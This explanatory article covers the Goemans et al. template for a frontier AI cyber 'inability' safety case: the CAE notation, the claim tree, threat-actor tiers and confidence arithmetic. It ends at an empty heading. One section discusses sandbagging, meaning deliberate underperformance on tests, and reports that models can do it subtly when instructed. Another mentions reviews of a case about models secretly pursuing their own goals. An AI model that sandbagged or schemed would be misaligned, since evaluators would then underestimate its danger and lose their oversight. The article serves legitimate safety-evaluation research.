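# Arthur Goemans's cyber safety case template and its use of Claims-Arguments-Evidence

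## Safety cases and the notations used to write them

In November 2024 Arthur Goemans and six co-authors published *Safety case template for frontier AI*, a template for arguing that a frontier AI model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, is too weak to pose unacceptable cyber risk. They offer it as a proof of concept for writing out the reasoning that developers already rely on when they treat weak test scores as a sign of safety. They worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and at the UK government's AI Safety Institute, which became the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

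A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Engineers usually write one before a large decision, such as whether to build a plant or put a machine into service. The developer writes the case, someone else reviews it, and a board or a regulator decides. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) identify four components: the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence behind those arguments, and the scope within which they hold. The developer bears the burden of proof, so reviewers presume that the system is unsafe until convinced otherwise.

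A safety case differs from a checklist because it must explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. Under prescriptive regulation, the authority writes rules for the product, such as a minimum wall thickness or a compulsory test, and a developer that follows them has complied whether or not the product turns out to be safe. Under goal-setting regulation, the authority names the outcome and the developer explains how it achieved that outcome. A statement about process ("We tested the system with the best available methods") or about the product ("the design conforms to the standard") is not a safety case without an explanation of why the remaining risk is acceptable. Developers can still cite standards under this approach, but they have to show that following them makes this particular system safe.

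Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, date the formal introduction of safety cases to the UK nuclear industry in 1965. Safety cases spread more widely later. According to Buhl and colleagues, after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, people in energy, petrochemicals and transport began to doubt the rule-based approach because it gave developers little reason to examine the safety of their systems as a whole. In the tradition Feakins and colleagues come from, a safety case is through-life, meaning that engineers start it during design and keep it current until they retire the system.

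### What regulators and purchasers ask for

The main reference for safety cases in UK nuclear power is the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), a guide for the regulator's own inspectors. The operator of a nuclear installation needs a licence under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965. Condition 23 of the licence requires an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety, and Conditions 14 and 15 require arrangements for writing such cases and reviewing them periodically. The operator has to show that it has reduced risks to a level "as low as reasonably practicable", a duty that goes back to the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974. In practice it lists the options it considered for reducing the risk, and it should reject an option only if it is less effective than the chosen one or grossly disproportionate. Top-level claims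 can be very specific, and one of the regulator's examples is that it is safe to restart a reactor with its graphite in its current condition and run it for a stated number of years. The operator needs a valid case for each stage from early design to decommissioning, but it may combine several stages in one document.

In UK aviation, safety cases are optional for air traffic services but compulsory for most military aircraft. Under the Civil Aviation Authority's *Air Traffic Services Safety Requirements* (CAP 670, 2019), a provider can demonstrate compliance directly or through safety assurance documents, which "may be in the form known as a safety case". *Air System Safety Cases*, part of the Military Aviation Authority's regulations, requires one for every air system on the UK Military Aircraft Register, apart from some categories of drone. The official responsible for acquiring the aircraft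 owns the case from the concept stage, and the operator takes it over before in-service flying puts anyone at risk. The operator then reviews it at least once every twelve months, and again after events such as an accident or a change in how crews use the aircraft. The Military Aviation Authority also tells owners to put the argument first, because even a large amount of evidence is "unexplained and therefore meaningless" without one.

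The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends that manufacturers of infusion pumps, which deliver fluids such as drugs into a patient at a controlled rate, submit a safety case when they seek clearance for a new or modified pump. Its guidance, *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014), followed injury reports and recalls that had pointed to software errors, confusing controls, dead batteries, failed alarms, and pumps that delivered too much or too little. To get clearance, a manufacturer must by law show that the pump is as safe and effective as one already on the market. The guidance also recommends a separate argument, often called a confidence case, that the hazard analysis is complete. It is not binding, and a manufacturer may take another route that satisfies the law. FDA reviewers check a manufacturer's arguments against data from pumps already on sale.

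Goemans and colleagues list nuclear energy, offshore development, aviation, railways, software and autonomous vehicles as fields that use safety cases. They do not list medical devices, but the AI Security Institute's accompanying post, *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, mentions healthcare.

### What a developer can argue about an AI model

In 2024, Clymer and colleagues sorted the possible arguments that an AI system is safe into four kinds, and Goemans and his co-authors build on that classification. If a criminal might use a model to break into a power company's network, a developer making an inability argument claims that the model could not do this even without safeguards. With a control argument, the developer claims that the safeguards prevent the model from doing it. With a trustworthiness argument, the developer accepts that the model may be able to do it but claims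 that it will reliably behave well anyway. The fourth kind is deference, where people rely on the judgement of AI advisers that have proved credible.

Goemans and colleagues chose the inability argument because it is the simplest and best understood of these, and because developers in 2024 were already relying on it, often implicitly. It suits weak models best. The AI Security Institute warns that confidence in an inability argument should fall as a model's test results approach the level considered dangerous, partly because it becomes less certain that the tests capture the abilities that matter. A developer whose model is near that level would also need to argue from safeguards. The larger argument usually still includes some claim about inability, since safeguards against human misuse help little if the model can cause harm on its own.

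### Claims-Arguments-Evidence

Neither the nuclear regulator nor the FDA prescribes a format, and a safety case can be plain prose. But long ones get hard to follow, so engineers have developed notations that show the reasoning clearly. The template uses one called Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE). In *The future of goal-based assurance cases*, Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra describe the approach behind CAE as practised at Adelard, their London consultancy. The writer of a safety case makes claims about a system and supports them with arguments and evidence.

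A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the pump delivers the drug at the rate the nurse has set". Claims near the top of a case tend to be broad, and those at the bottom should be narrow enough for the author to check against evidence, such as test results, calculations, operating records or expert opinion. The word "argument" causes some confusion because, as the Office for Nuclear Regulation points out, some people use it for the whole web of sub-claims between the top claim and the evidence, while others use it for the reasoning that justifies a single link. Goemans and his co-authors use it in the second sense, for which "argument step" is a clearer name.

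An argument step often holds only under a certain condition. For example, if an author splits the claim "no overdose" into a list of causes, the list has to be complete. In CAE, the author records that condition as a side-claim attached to the step. Goemans and colleagues also record defeaters, which are reasons why a claim, a piece of evidence or an argument step may fail.

Bloomfield and Netkachova (2014), in *Building Blocks for Assurance Cases*, analysed the structure of real cases and derived five reusable blocks from them. The blocks are shown here with examples from an infusion pump.

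| Block | What the author does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposition | Splits a claim into parts that together cover it | Treats each cause of overdose separately |
| Substitution | Replaces a claim with one about a similar object | Argues from tested pumps to the pumps on sale |
| Concretion | Gives a vague claim precise terms | Defines "overdose" as a set margin above the prescribed dose |
| Calculation | Works out a value from other values | Derives the pump's failure rate from those of its parts |
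| Evidence incorporation | Ties a bottom-level claim directly to evidence | Cites a flow-test report |

The template relies mainly on two Claims-Arguments-Evidence blocks, decomposition and substitution. Each type of block has a typical weak point, so a reviewer who sees "substitution" knows to ask how similar the two objects are.

### Goal Structuring Notation

Researchers at the University of York developed the main alternative, Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), in the early 1990s after they had trouble expressing safety arguments in the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's general scheme for laying out the parts of an argument. Tim Kelly, whose York doctoral thesis appeared in 1998, added systematic methods for building and maintaining GSN diagrams, along with "safety case patterns", argument fragments that engineers can reuse across systems. A group of industrial and academic users issued a common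 standard in November 2011. The *GSN Community Standard* (2018), from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), is the second version, and a third followed in 2021.

GSN has six elements. Goals are claims, and solutions are the evidence for them. A strategy explains how the author breaks a goal into sub-goals. The other three give background. Context describes the setting or defines a term, an assumption is something the author takes as given, and a justification is a reason for choosing a goal or strategy. Two kinds of arrow connect the elements. A "supported by" arrow runs from a goal or strategy to whatever supports it, and an "in context of" arrow links a goal or strategy to its background.

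### One argument in both notations

Suppose a manufacturer wants to argue that its infusion pump will not overdose a patient. The FDA's tables of hazards supply some causes to rule out. The drug can run freely into the patient under gravity if a valve breaks or the pump sits too high, the pumping mechanism can drift out of calibration, and a user can strike a key twice and enter the wrong dose. In CAE a first attempt might look like this:

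- Claim: The pump does not overdose a patient.
- Argument step (decomposition): Split the claim by cause of overdose.
- Side-claim: The three causes below are the only ones. Evidence: the hazard analysis.
- Sub-claim 1: The drug cannot run freely into the patient. Evidence: tests with a broken valve and with the pump raised well above the patient.
- Sub-claim 2: The pump delivers the drug at the set rate. Evidence: flow measurements on a sample of pumps.
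- Sub-claim 3: A mistyped dose does not reach the patient. Evidence: trials with nurses.

The side-claim is false because the FDA also lists patients who request too many boluses, the extra doses that some pumps give on demand. The manufacturer must either add a fourth sub-claim or narrow the top claim to pumps without that feature. Sub-claim 2 also needs more work, because measurements on a sample support a claim about every pump on sale only if the sample is representative. A fuller version would show the inference from the sample to every pump as a substitution with its own side-claim.

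Here is the same argument in GSN, with the manufacturer taking the narrower option:

- Goal: The pump does not overdose a patient.
- Context: Adult hospital patients, on a pump that gives no doses on demand.
- Strategy: Argue over each cause of overdose in the hazard analysis.
- Justification: A pump can overdose a patient only through some identifiable cause, so it is enough to rule out each one.
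- Assumption: The hazard analysis found every cause.
- Sub-goals: The three sub-claims above.
- Solutions: The reports of the tests and trials.

The two versions share a structure but differ in emphasis. GSN puts the setting in its own box, while a CAE reader would have to find it in the wording of the top claim. The GSN version also includes a reason for arguing cause by cause, which the CAE version leaves out. CAE is better at showing whether the argument is complete. A GSN author takes an assumption as given, so the diagram looks finished with nothing underneath it, whereas a CAE side-claim needs evidence like any other claim, and a reviewer will notice if it has none. Some of this difference comes more from habit than logic, since a careful GSN author can turn the assumption into a goal and support it, which is roughly what the FDA wants from a confidence case.

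Goemans and colleagues chose CAE over GSN because its visual syntax is simpler and they wanted readers who knew neither notation to be able to follow the paper. However, CAE's basic set has no separate element for context, so a developer who adapts the template has to write the setting into the claims, including who can use the model and whether they can download it or only reach it through the company's servers.

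## How the template argues from test results to "no unacceptable cyber risk"

Goemans and colleagues start from the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and break it down until test results can settle what is left. They number the claims by level, so a reader can trace a failure at the bottom back up to the top. In their labels C stands for a claim, E for evidence and D for a defeater, and an "x" after the level number marks a side-claim. This is the main line of the argument, in simplified wording:

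| Claim | Argument step | Sub-claims | Side-claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system is safe overall | Decomposition by type of risk | C1.1 (cyber), plus others such as loss of control | C1.x: the list is complete, and the risks are acceptable together |
| C1.1: no unacceptable cyber risk | Decomposition by type of attack | C2.1 (conventional), C2.2 (novel) | C2.x: every attack is one or the other |
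| C2.1: no uplift in conventional attacks | Decomposition by risk model | C3.1 and other risk models | C3.x: the choice of risk models is sound |
| C3.1: no uplift for a technical non-expert against critical infrastructure | Substitution of test tasks | C4.1 (finding vulnerabilities), C4.2 (exploiting them) | C4.x: the tasks and thresholds are adequate |
| C4.1: the model stays within the threshold on discovery tasks | Decomposition by test setup | C6.1 and other setups | C6.x: the setups suit the risk model |
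| C6.1: it does so in one particular setup | Substitution of a recorded result | C7.1 (the score) | C7.x: the testers drew out the model's full ability |

The claims at levels 5 and 8 support two of the side-claims, C4.x and C7.x.

### From overall safety to one kind of attack

The top row lies outside the template, and Goemans et al. include it to show where a cyber argument would fit in a full safety case. Its side-claim requires a developer to show that it has found every major type of risk, and that several risks, each acceptable alone, do not add up to an unacceptable one. Goemans et al. expect developers to rely here on outside assessors, including governments, and on standard hazard analysis methods. If anyone can download the model, the developer cannot take it back, so the analysis has to look further ahead.

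The template then splits cyber risk into conventional and novel attacks because the two need different treatment. Conventional attacks use techniques that defenders already see and understand, so a developer can list them and test for them. Novel attacks would be new forms that AI makes possible. Nobody can list these in advance, so the support for C2.2 consists of plans for after release. The developer monitors the model's use and the wider threat landscape, revises the safety case if something new turns up, and has an emergency protocol for taking the model offline. Two defeaters are that harm may spread faster than the developer can notice and respond (D2.1) and that developers have strong incentives not to shut down their own product (D2.2). The template leaves both unanswered, and Feakins and colleagues object that no argument step connects C2.2 to its evidence.

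Goemans and his co-authors treat C2.x as true by logic, since they regard conventional and novel attacks as opposites. But their appendix defines conventional attacks as "well-understood and currently observed" and novel attacks as "currently unknown", so a technique that defenders have seen but do not yet understand is neither. A developer could fix this by defining every attack that is not conventional as novel, although C2.2 would then have to cover more attacks.

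*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) gives the full wording of C2.1, which rules out uplift "in any realistic setting even absent safeguards". To support this claim, the developer divides conventional attacks into risk models, each with a threat actor, a way of causing harm and a target. The way of causing harm might be malware or spear phishing, which uses personal details to trick someone into revealing sensitive information. The target might be a poorly defended company or a power grid.

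There are far too many combinations to test, so the template calls for developers to evaluate at least the "easiest" risk models, those that require the least sophisticated abilities. The reasoning is that a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to be of much concern elsewhere. This is plausible for a model that is weak at everything, but less so for one with uneven abilities, which might be of little use to a beginner and still save an expert weeks on one difficult step.

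The developer also has to know which attacks are easiest. The defeater at this level (D3.1) is that governments keep some attack methods secret for national security reasons. Goemans et al. suggest working with national cybersecurity authorities, which may know of methods the developer does not.

### The ladder of threat actors

The template ranks attackers on seven tiers. The descriptions below come from its appendix.

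| Threat actor | Background | Resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| Non-technical novice | No coding or security skills, such as a disgruntled worker | Up to $1,000 and several weeks |
| Technical non-expert | Some technical skill but little or no security knowledge, such as a data analyst | Up to $1,000 and several weeks |
| Cybersecurity apprentice | 1–3 years of professional experience, or a less skilled hacker for hire | Up to $1,000 and several weeks |
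| Cybersecurity practitioner | 3–10 years, with a specialism | Up to $1,000 |
| Cybersecurity expert | No description given | No figure given |
| Moderately resourced state | Many specialists across the field | Up to $1–10 million and several months |
| Well-resourced state | The same, with state infrastructure and custom-built systems | $10 million to $1 billion, and years |

The AI Security Institute (AISI) grades its own test tasks on a similar scale. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, describes a set of 70 tasks, with 18 for technical non-experts, 25 for apprentices, 19 for practitioners and 8 for experts, meaning people with ten or more years of experience.

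In the template, uplift means that someone using the model performs like an attacker from a higher tier. In C3.1, the risk model that the authors work through in full, uplift would mean that a technical non-expert reaches the level of an apprentice in finding or exploiting vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. A vulnerability is a flaw in a system that lets an attacker get in or do damage.

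This definition gives developers something they can measure, but it leaves out help that does not move an attacker up a tier, such as a model that lets an apprentice attack fifty companies instead of five. Goemans and his co-authors list larger and more frequent attacks as a subject for further research. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) treats such effects separately: attacks may succeed more often, become more frequent, or target richer and better defended victims.

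### From the attacker to a test score

Developers cannot have a data analyst attack a real power grid as a test, so the template uses capture-the-flag challenges instead. In these exercises, the solver has to break into or examine a system to find a hidden string of characters. They are easy to mark because the solver either finds the string or does not, and evaluators can build them at many levels of difficulty. One suite covers discovery, with tasks that range from locating a known flaw from a short description, through flaws that existing software tools can already detect, to complex new ones. Another suite covers exploitation.

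This substitution works only if poor results on the tasks mean that the model is no help in an attack, which is claim C4.x. The template divides this claim into one about the tasks (C5.1) and one about the thresholds (C5.2). The tasks are adequate if they resemble the steps of a real attack or predict success in one for some other reason.

The thresholds need human baselines because a raw score alone doesn't show where a model falls on the ladder. If a model solves a quarter of the tasks, evaluators cannot tell whether that is dangerous until they know how many a technical non-expert and an apprentice solve with only an internet search to help them. Goemans and his co-authors consider experiments the ideal way to set these baselines, though volunteers may not share the motives and practical constraints of real attackers. Developers can also ask experts to estimate how each kind of attacker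 would score, which is cheaper but makes the threshold a matter of judgement.

Evaluators may have an incentive to pick tasks that the model fails, for example under commercial pressure to release it (D5.1). This seems the most worrying defeater at this level, because the resulting safety case would still look sound. Goemans and his coauthors suggest that outsiders check the selection or that developers follow a common standard for tasks. A model's abilities can also interact, making it more useful in practice than its scores on separate tasks suggest (D5.2).

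The developer then chooses how to run the tests. In a human uplift experiment, people attempt the tasks with the model's help. This comes closest to the situation in C3.1 but is expensive and hard to do well. In an automated evaluation, the model works as an agent, taking actions in software on its own. Goemans and his coauthors want this covered too, because an attacker with some technical skill could build such an agent and get more out of it than out of a conversation. Their example falls between the two: the evaluation is automated, but a person can give the model prompts or other guidance. Claim C7.1 is that the model scored no higher than the apprentice baseline, and a second reviewer checks the result for errors.

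### Weak elicitation and deliberate underperformance

A low score is reassuring only if the testers drew out the model's best performance. Goemans and colleagues assume that a failure to do so has only two important causes. The testers may not have tried hard enough (prosaic underelicitation), which C8.1 rules out, or the model may have underperformed on purpose (sandbagging), which C8.2 rules out.

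C8.1 fails if the testers' efforts fall short of what the attacker in the risk model could foreseeably manage. Under the template, limited elicitation is therefore acceptable for unsophisticated attackers, but testers should use the best available methods for sophisticated ones. Those methods include better prompts, tools such as a web browser, scaffolding (software around the model that lets it plan and act over many steps) and fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task done well). Testers should keep going until more work brings little improvement. The developer can offer as evidence its records of the process, independent reviews of those records, audits of the company and signs that it follows public leaderboards for new techniques.

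However, some people keep their improvements to themselves (D8.1), and a state may own a private database of vulnerabilities that would make its fine-tuning far more effective than the developer's (D8.2). The template addresses both problems by setting the threshold low enough that some hidden improvement would not make the model dangerous.

Later measurements suggest that the margin would have to be wide. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, describes how two weeks of concentrated work on one model's scaffolding raised its score on cyber tasks by nearly ten percentage points. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* examined the number of tokens, or chunks of text, that a model may process in one attempt. Working with the security company Irregular, AISI found that recent models could make good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger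 than usual. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. AISI concluded in a follow-up across several fields, *More compute, more capability*, that a score is only a lower bound if the model's success rate is still rising when the test stops.

These findings weaken the idea that limited elicitation is enough for unsophisticated attackers. A run with 50 million tokens cost AISI about $10 on average and never more than $60. The template assumes that even a technical non-expert can spend up to $1,000, which would pay for around a hundred runs at the average cost. A developer who tests with a small token budget could therefore fail C8.1 under the template's own definition of the attacker.

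The main evidence against sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on tests, comes from supervised fine-tuning. Developers would train the model directly on successful solutions, and Goemans and colleagues argue that a sandbagging model could not resist this training without a sudden large jump in ability (D8.3). Developers can look for such jumps by tracking performance across successive models in a family. But fine-tuning can also fail for reasons other than sandbagging. The examples may suit the model poorly, or the model may learn them without being able to apply them to new tasks.

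In 2024, Goemans and his co-authors thought it very unlikely that current models could sandbag. By December 2025, AISI had confirmed that models could do so subtly when instructed to, though it had not caught any doing so without being told to during its tests. It also found that its detection methods became less accurate on a more complex task with a larger model. These findings make C8.2 harder to support for strong models than Goemans and his co-authors expected.

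### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has 40 discovery tasks. Using only internet search, technical non-experts solve 6 on average and apprentices solve 14. The model solves 9. That is more than the non-experts, but only a rise to the apprentice's level counts on the ladder, so C7.1 holds. If the testers elicited the model properly and the other setups give similar results, C4.1 holds too. If the results on exploitation and the other risk models are equally good, the developer can claim C2.1, and then C1.1 if C2.2 also holds.

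Now an outside team tries the same model with a free public scaffold and a larger token budget, and it solves 15.

C8.1 fails first, because a technical non-expert could have used the same scaffold. If the improvement had depended on a state's private database, C8.1 could still have held for this risk model, but not for one in which the attacker is a state. C7.x fails along with C8.1. The original C7.1 is still true as a record of the model scoring 9 in that test, but it no longer supports any conclusion about what the model can do. The new score of 15 is above the apprentice's 14, so C6.1 and C4.1 are false.

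C3.1 is less clear-cut because Goemans and colleagues describe the risk model in one place as discovering "and" exploiting vulnerabilities and in another as discovering "or" exploiting them. If an attacker needs help with both, a model that still fails the exploitation tasks might pose no problem. But the template supports C3.1 with both C4.1 and C4.2, so the developer can't assert C3.1 without C4.1. C2.1 covers every conventional risk model, so it fails if the claim about any one of them fails, and C1.1 then fails too. C2.2 is unaffected but cannot support C1.1 alone.

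The developer has lost its argument that the model could not help a data analyst break into a power company. C1.1 may still be true, because solving 15 puzzles does not prove that the model would help. The developer could run a human uplift experiment to find out whether the tasks exaggerate the danger. To argue from safeguards instead, it would need a new claim in place of C2.1, which is about the model without them.

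Even the first result left less margin than it appeared to. If the 40 tasks are a random sample and the two scores are independent, the standard error of the gap between 9 and 14 is about four tasks, nearly as large as the gap itself. C7.1 is also worded slightly too leniently. A model that solved exactly 14 tasks would pass because it scored no higher than an apprentice, even though the template counts matching an apprentice as uplift. A conservative threshold would address both problems. With a limit of 8, for example, the developer would have had to stop at the first result.

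### Why the risk threshold has no number

None of the example's many numbers defines "unacceptable" in C1.1. A quantitative threshold might limit how many percentage points a developer can add to the chance of criminals causing a given amount of economic damage. Goemans and colleagues decided against one because nobody could evaluate it reliably. They worried that linking test scores to a precise level of risk would suggest more rigour than the field had achieved. They thought a qualitative threshold was more honest, although it leaves a lot of room for interpretation.

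They rely here on *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), which explains why the estimates are so poor. There have been few incidents to learn from, and the worst outcomes are rare events, which risk estimates handle badly. The relevant knowledge is also divided, since companies know what their models can do while governments know more about attackers and about weaknesses in society's defences. The paper still recommends that companies define risk thresholds and use them to help set capability thresholds, which name the abilities a model must not have. It recommends that companies then base their decisions mainly on the capability thresholds.

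The template has only the capability threshold. A developer who follows it treats a rise from non-expert to apprentice as the point where risk becomes unacceptable, but no step in the argument shows that risk becomes unacceptable there. Koessler and colleagues point out that a risk threshold fixed in advance can stop a company from deciding afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. A qualitative threshold gives much weaker protection against that.

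Researchers have since tried to supply the missing numbers. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* first estimates the risk from attackers who make little or no use of AI. It then combines experts' estimates of how much a given benchmark score would change each factor in that risk to produce an overall estimate. This connects test scores to harm in a way that the template does not, but it relies on expert judgement, so false precision remains a worry.

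The template leaves out a model's benefits for a different reason. Goemans and his colleagues accept that the right level of risk depends on what society gains from a model, for example if it also helps defenders find and repair flaws. They consider this weighing a value judgement outside the scope of their paper, and they assume someone has already made it in setting the acceptable level of risk. A developer who also included benefits in the argument would count them twice. Koessler and colleagues think regulators are the most legitimate people to set that level, but the template does not depend on who sets it.

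## Gaps in the argument and how much confidence it supports

### The missing step under C2.2

Claim C2.2, that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, is the least developed part of the template. Goemans and colleagues support it only with plans for monitoring, revision and emergency shutdown, and Feakins and colleagues object that the argument step is missing.

CAE allows an author to attach evidence directly to a claim that does little more than restate it, as C7.1 does with a test score. But C2.2 claims much more than its evidence supports. The plans show that the developer could respond to a novel attack, but not that no such attack will happen or that the response would come before serious harm. Adding an argument step therefore could not justify the conclusion that there is "no risk".

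The template also combines an inability argument for known attacks with a control argument for unknown ones. C2.1 is an inability claim, but the plans for monitoring and shutdown are safeguards, which Barrett and colleagues describe as a control mechanism. The simplest repair is to weaken C2.2. C1.1 rules out only unacceptable risk, so it would be enough to claim that the developer would take the model offline before the harm passed a stated limit.

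### Rebuilding the claim with Assurance 2.0

Barrett and colleagues wrote out roughly this kind of argument using Assurance 2.0, a method for judging how much confidence a safety case deserves. Robin Bloomfield, who co-wrote the work on CAE's building blocks, and John Rushby of the research institute SRI introduced it in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). The safety case's author first builds a positive case in which every step is deductive, so if the sub-claims and the side-claim are true, the claim above them must be true too. Reviewers then look for defeaters, and the author has to refute each one or change the system or the argument. Finally, the author lists the remaining doubts, and someone decides whether the risk they pose is small enough to accept.

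The expanded version of C2.2 includes these two branches. All the figures are hypothetical.

- C2.2.1: The developer detects a novel type of attack and takes the model offline within 7 days.
  - Sub-claims: Monitoring detects every novel attack within 1 day. The developer updates the safety case within 5 days of detection. It takes the model offline within 1 day of the top-level claim becoming false.
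  - Side-claim: These activities follow one another without delay.
- C2.2.3: A novel attack that uses AI does not cause more than $1 billion of harm over 7 days.
  - Sub-claim: No past novel attack caused losses above $1 billion in the 7 days after its detection.
  - Side-claim: There is a sound theory for reasoning from past attacks to AI-enabled ones.

The side-claims are the main improvement on the original. The deadlines of one day, five days and one day add up to seven days only if there are no gaps between them. If managers spend two days debating whether the updated safety case still holds, the model goes offline on day nine, even though the developer met all three deadlines. Without the side-claim, a reviewer could check all three sub-claims and miss the delay.

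The second branch depends mostly on its side-claim, and past losses are a poor guide to attacks that are new by definition. The historical sub-claim also covers only the period after detection, so it leaves out any harm done before then. Taking a model offline does not stop malware that attackers have already built with it. Barrett and colleagues do not present the fragment as a strong argument, and they point out that it covers only financial harm.

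Barrett and colleagues also found a problem that better drafting will not solve. Monitoring will probably miss some novel attacks, so some doubt about it will remain. Assurance 2.0 requires a risk assessment of that doubt, but the developer turned to monitoring because nobody could assess the risk of attacks that nobody can yet describe. They suggest putting more emphasis on resilience, which would mean arguing that society could withstand an attack the developer failed to foresee.

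### Types of defeater

The right response to a defeater depends on whether it targets a claim, the evidence or the argument step.

A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false. For example, some past attacks went undetected for weeks, which counts against the claim that monitoring detects every novel attack within a day. The developer has to improve its monitoring or claim less. An undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence. If a second reviewer finds that the marking software rejected correct answers, the model's low score on the discovery tasks is unreliable, and the developer has to mark or run the tests again. An undercutting defeater casts doubt on whether the evidence supports the claim, without disputing either one. The score may be accurate but still be weak evidence about real attacks, because the tasks separately test skills that are more dangerous in combination,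 and running the same tests again would not fix that.

The same evidence can both rebut a claim and undercut an inference that depends on it. Suppose a developer has successfully rehearsed its emergency protocol, but there is evidence that managers under commercial pressure would not follow it. That evidence rebuts the side-claim that the rehearsal was realistic, and so undercuts the inference that a real shutdown would work too.

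Under Assurance 2.0, an unresolved defeater leaves the claim it targets and every claim above it unsupported. The two defeaters to C2.2 remain unanswered, so by this standard the template does not yet support C2.2 or C1.1. This gap is less serious than it sounds because Goemans and colleagues say that a full safety case would have to include mitigations.

There is some evidence that looking for defeaters is worth the effort. For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 people who had worked on real cases, 12 of whom had used defeaters. One said their organisation had already been producing safety cases for each release of a product when it first tried the technique and found about 25 new problems, roughly half of them hard to fix.

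*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a similar experience. Six outside reviewers, each working about one day a week for three months, applied Assurance 2.0 to Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. DeepMind had argued that a model would need the stealth of a top human expert to do so. The reviewers responded by citing two accidents. In 2012, a faulty software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes, and in 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. Both accidents required only access to an important system and a failure of ordinary checks, not stealth. They rebut DeepMind's assumption about stealth, but they don't show that Gemini was dangerous.

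### From true-or-false claims to probabilities

Goemans and colleagues acknowledge a more general weakness in their binary claims: the argument treats a claim as 100% true once a developer has supported it. A long chain of claims that are each only likely then looks as solid as a chain of near-certainties, and a decision-maker cannot see how the doubts accumulate. Goemans and colleagues suggest giving each claim a probability and using these to work up to the probability of the top-level claim.

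Barrett and colleagues tried this on C2.2.1. An assessor must give a value to seven components of that fragment: the three sub-claims given their evidence, a side-claim for each of those three links, and the side-claim about delays. Each value expresses how strongly the assessor believes that the component holds, so 95% confidence in C2.2.1 means 5% doubt that the developer would meet the deadline, not a 5% chance of an attack.

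They used two methods of calculation from Assurance 2.0. The product method multiplies the seven values. The sum of doubts method takes the doubt in each component, which is 1 minus the confidence, and subtracts the total from 1. To reach 95% overall, an assessor needs about 99.3% in every component under either method:

- Product: 0.993⁷ ≈ 0.952
- Sum of doubts: 1 − 7 × 0.007 = 0.951

Lower values give much worse results:

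| Confidence in each of 7 components | Product | Sum of doubts |
|---|---|---|
| 99.3% | 95% | 95% |
| 95% | 70% | 65% |
| 90% | 48% | 30% |

Barrett and colleagues used illustrative confidence values of 60% to 90%. Multiplying them gave an overall confidence of 17%, and the sum of doubts gave zero. A full safety case would be far larger than this fragment. If it had 50 such components, each would need a confidence of about 99.9% for the product to reach 95%. That figure seems hard to justify for a prediction about how managers will behave in an emergency.

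Both methods assume that all seven components must hold. The product method also assumes that they are independent, so learning that one holds doesn't change the probability of the others. Barrett and colleagues list independence as an assumption of both methods, but the sum of doubts does not need it, because the chance that at least one component fails is never greater than the sum of their separate chances. The sum of doubts therefore gives a lower bound on overall confidence. The true figure could be well above it if the components tend to fail together, for example because one underfunded team runs both the monitoring and the emergency protocol. If seven components at 95% could only fail together, overall confidence would be 95%.

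The calculation also penalises careful authors, because each side-claim they write down lowers the result even though the doubt was already there. If Barrett and colleagues had left out their four side-claims, 95% confidence in each of the other three components would have given 86% instead of 70%, even though the argument would have been worse. Assurance 2.0 lets assessors adjust the result upwards to compensate, but the size of the adjustment is a matter of judgement.

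### When separate lines of support help

The results change if several separate reasons support the same claim. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby, who invented the method, no longer recommend the product or the sum of doubts for general use, because both give very low confidence in the top claim of almost any argument. They now choose the calculation based on how the sub-claims relate to one another.

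For independent lines of support, they multiply the doubts instead of the confidences. Suppose a developer looks for novel attacks in criminals' online chat groups and in reports that companies' security teams share, and is 80% confident that either source alone would reveal every attack in time. If the two fail independently, the doubt is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and confidence rises to 96%. But a skilled attacker may hide from both. If both sources miss the same attacks, the second adds nothing and confidence stays at 80%. The developer therefore needs a side-claim that the sources are independent, and any doubt about that claim lowers the 96% figure.

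Bloomfield and Rushby also reworked the fragment about the 7-day deadline. Its three sub-claims form a chain, since the developer can update the safety case only after detecting an attack, and takes the model offline only after that. Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding, so multiplying them is exact and doesn't require independence. They get 21.8%, or 17% after also multiplying by the 80% confidence in the side-claim about delays. The result in this example is low because the inputs are low, not because the method is overcautious.

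They recommend a weighted average when sub-claims cover separate hazards or operating conditions. This would overstate confidence if applied to the template's split between conventional and novel attacks. If a developer had 95% confidence in C2.1 and 80% in C2.2, and gave conventional attacks four-fifths of the weight, the average would be 92%. But C1.1 is true only if both claims are true, so confidence in it cannot exceed 80%. An average makes sense for a claim about a single event that will fall under one condition or another.

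### The dispute over putting numbers on confidence

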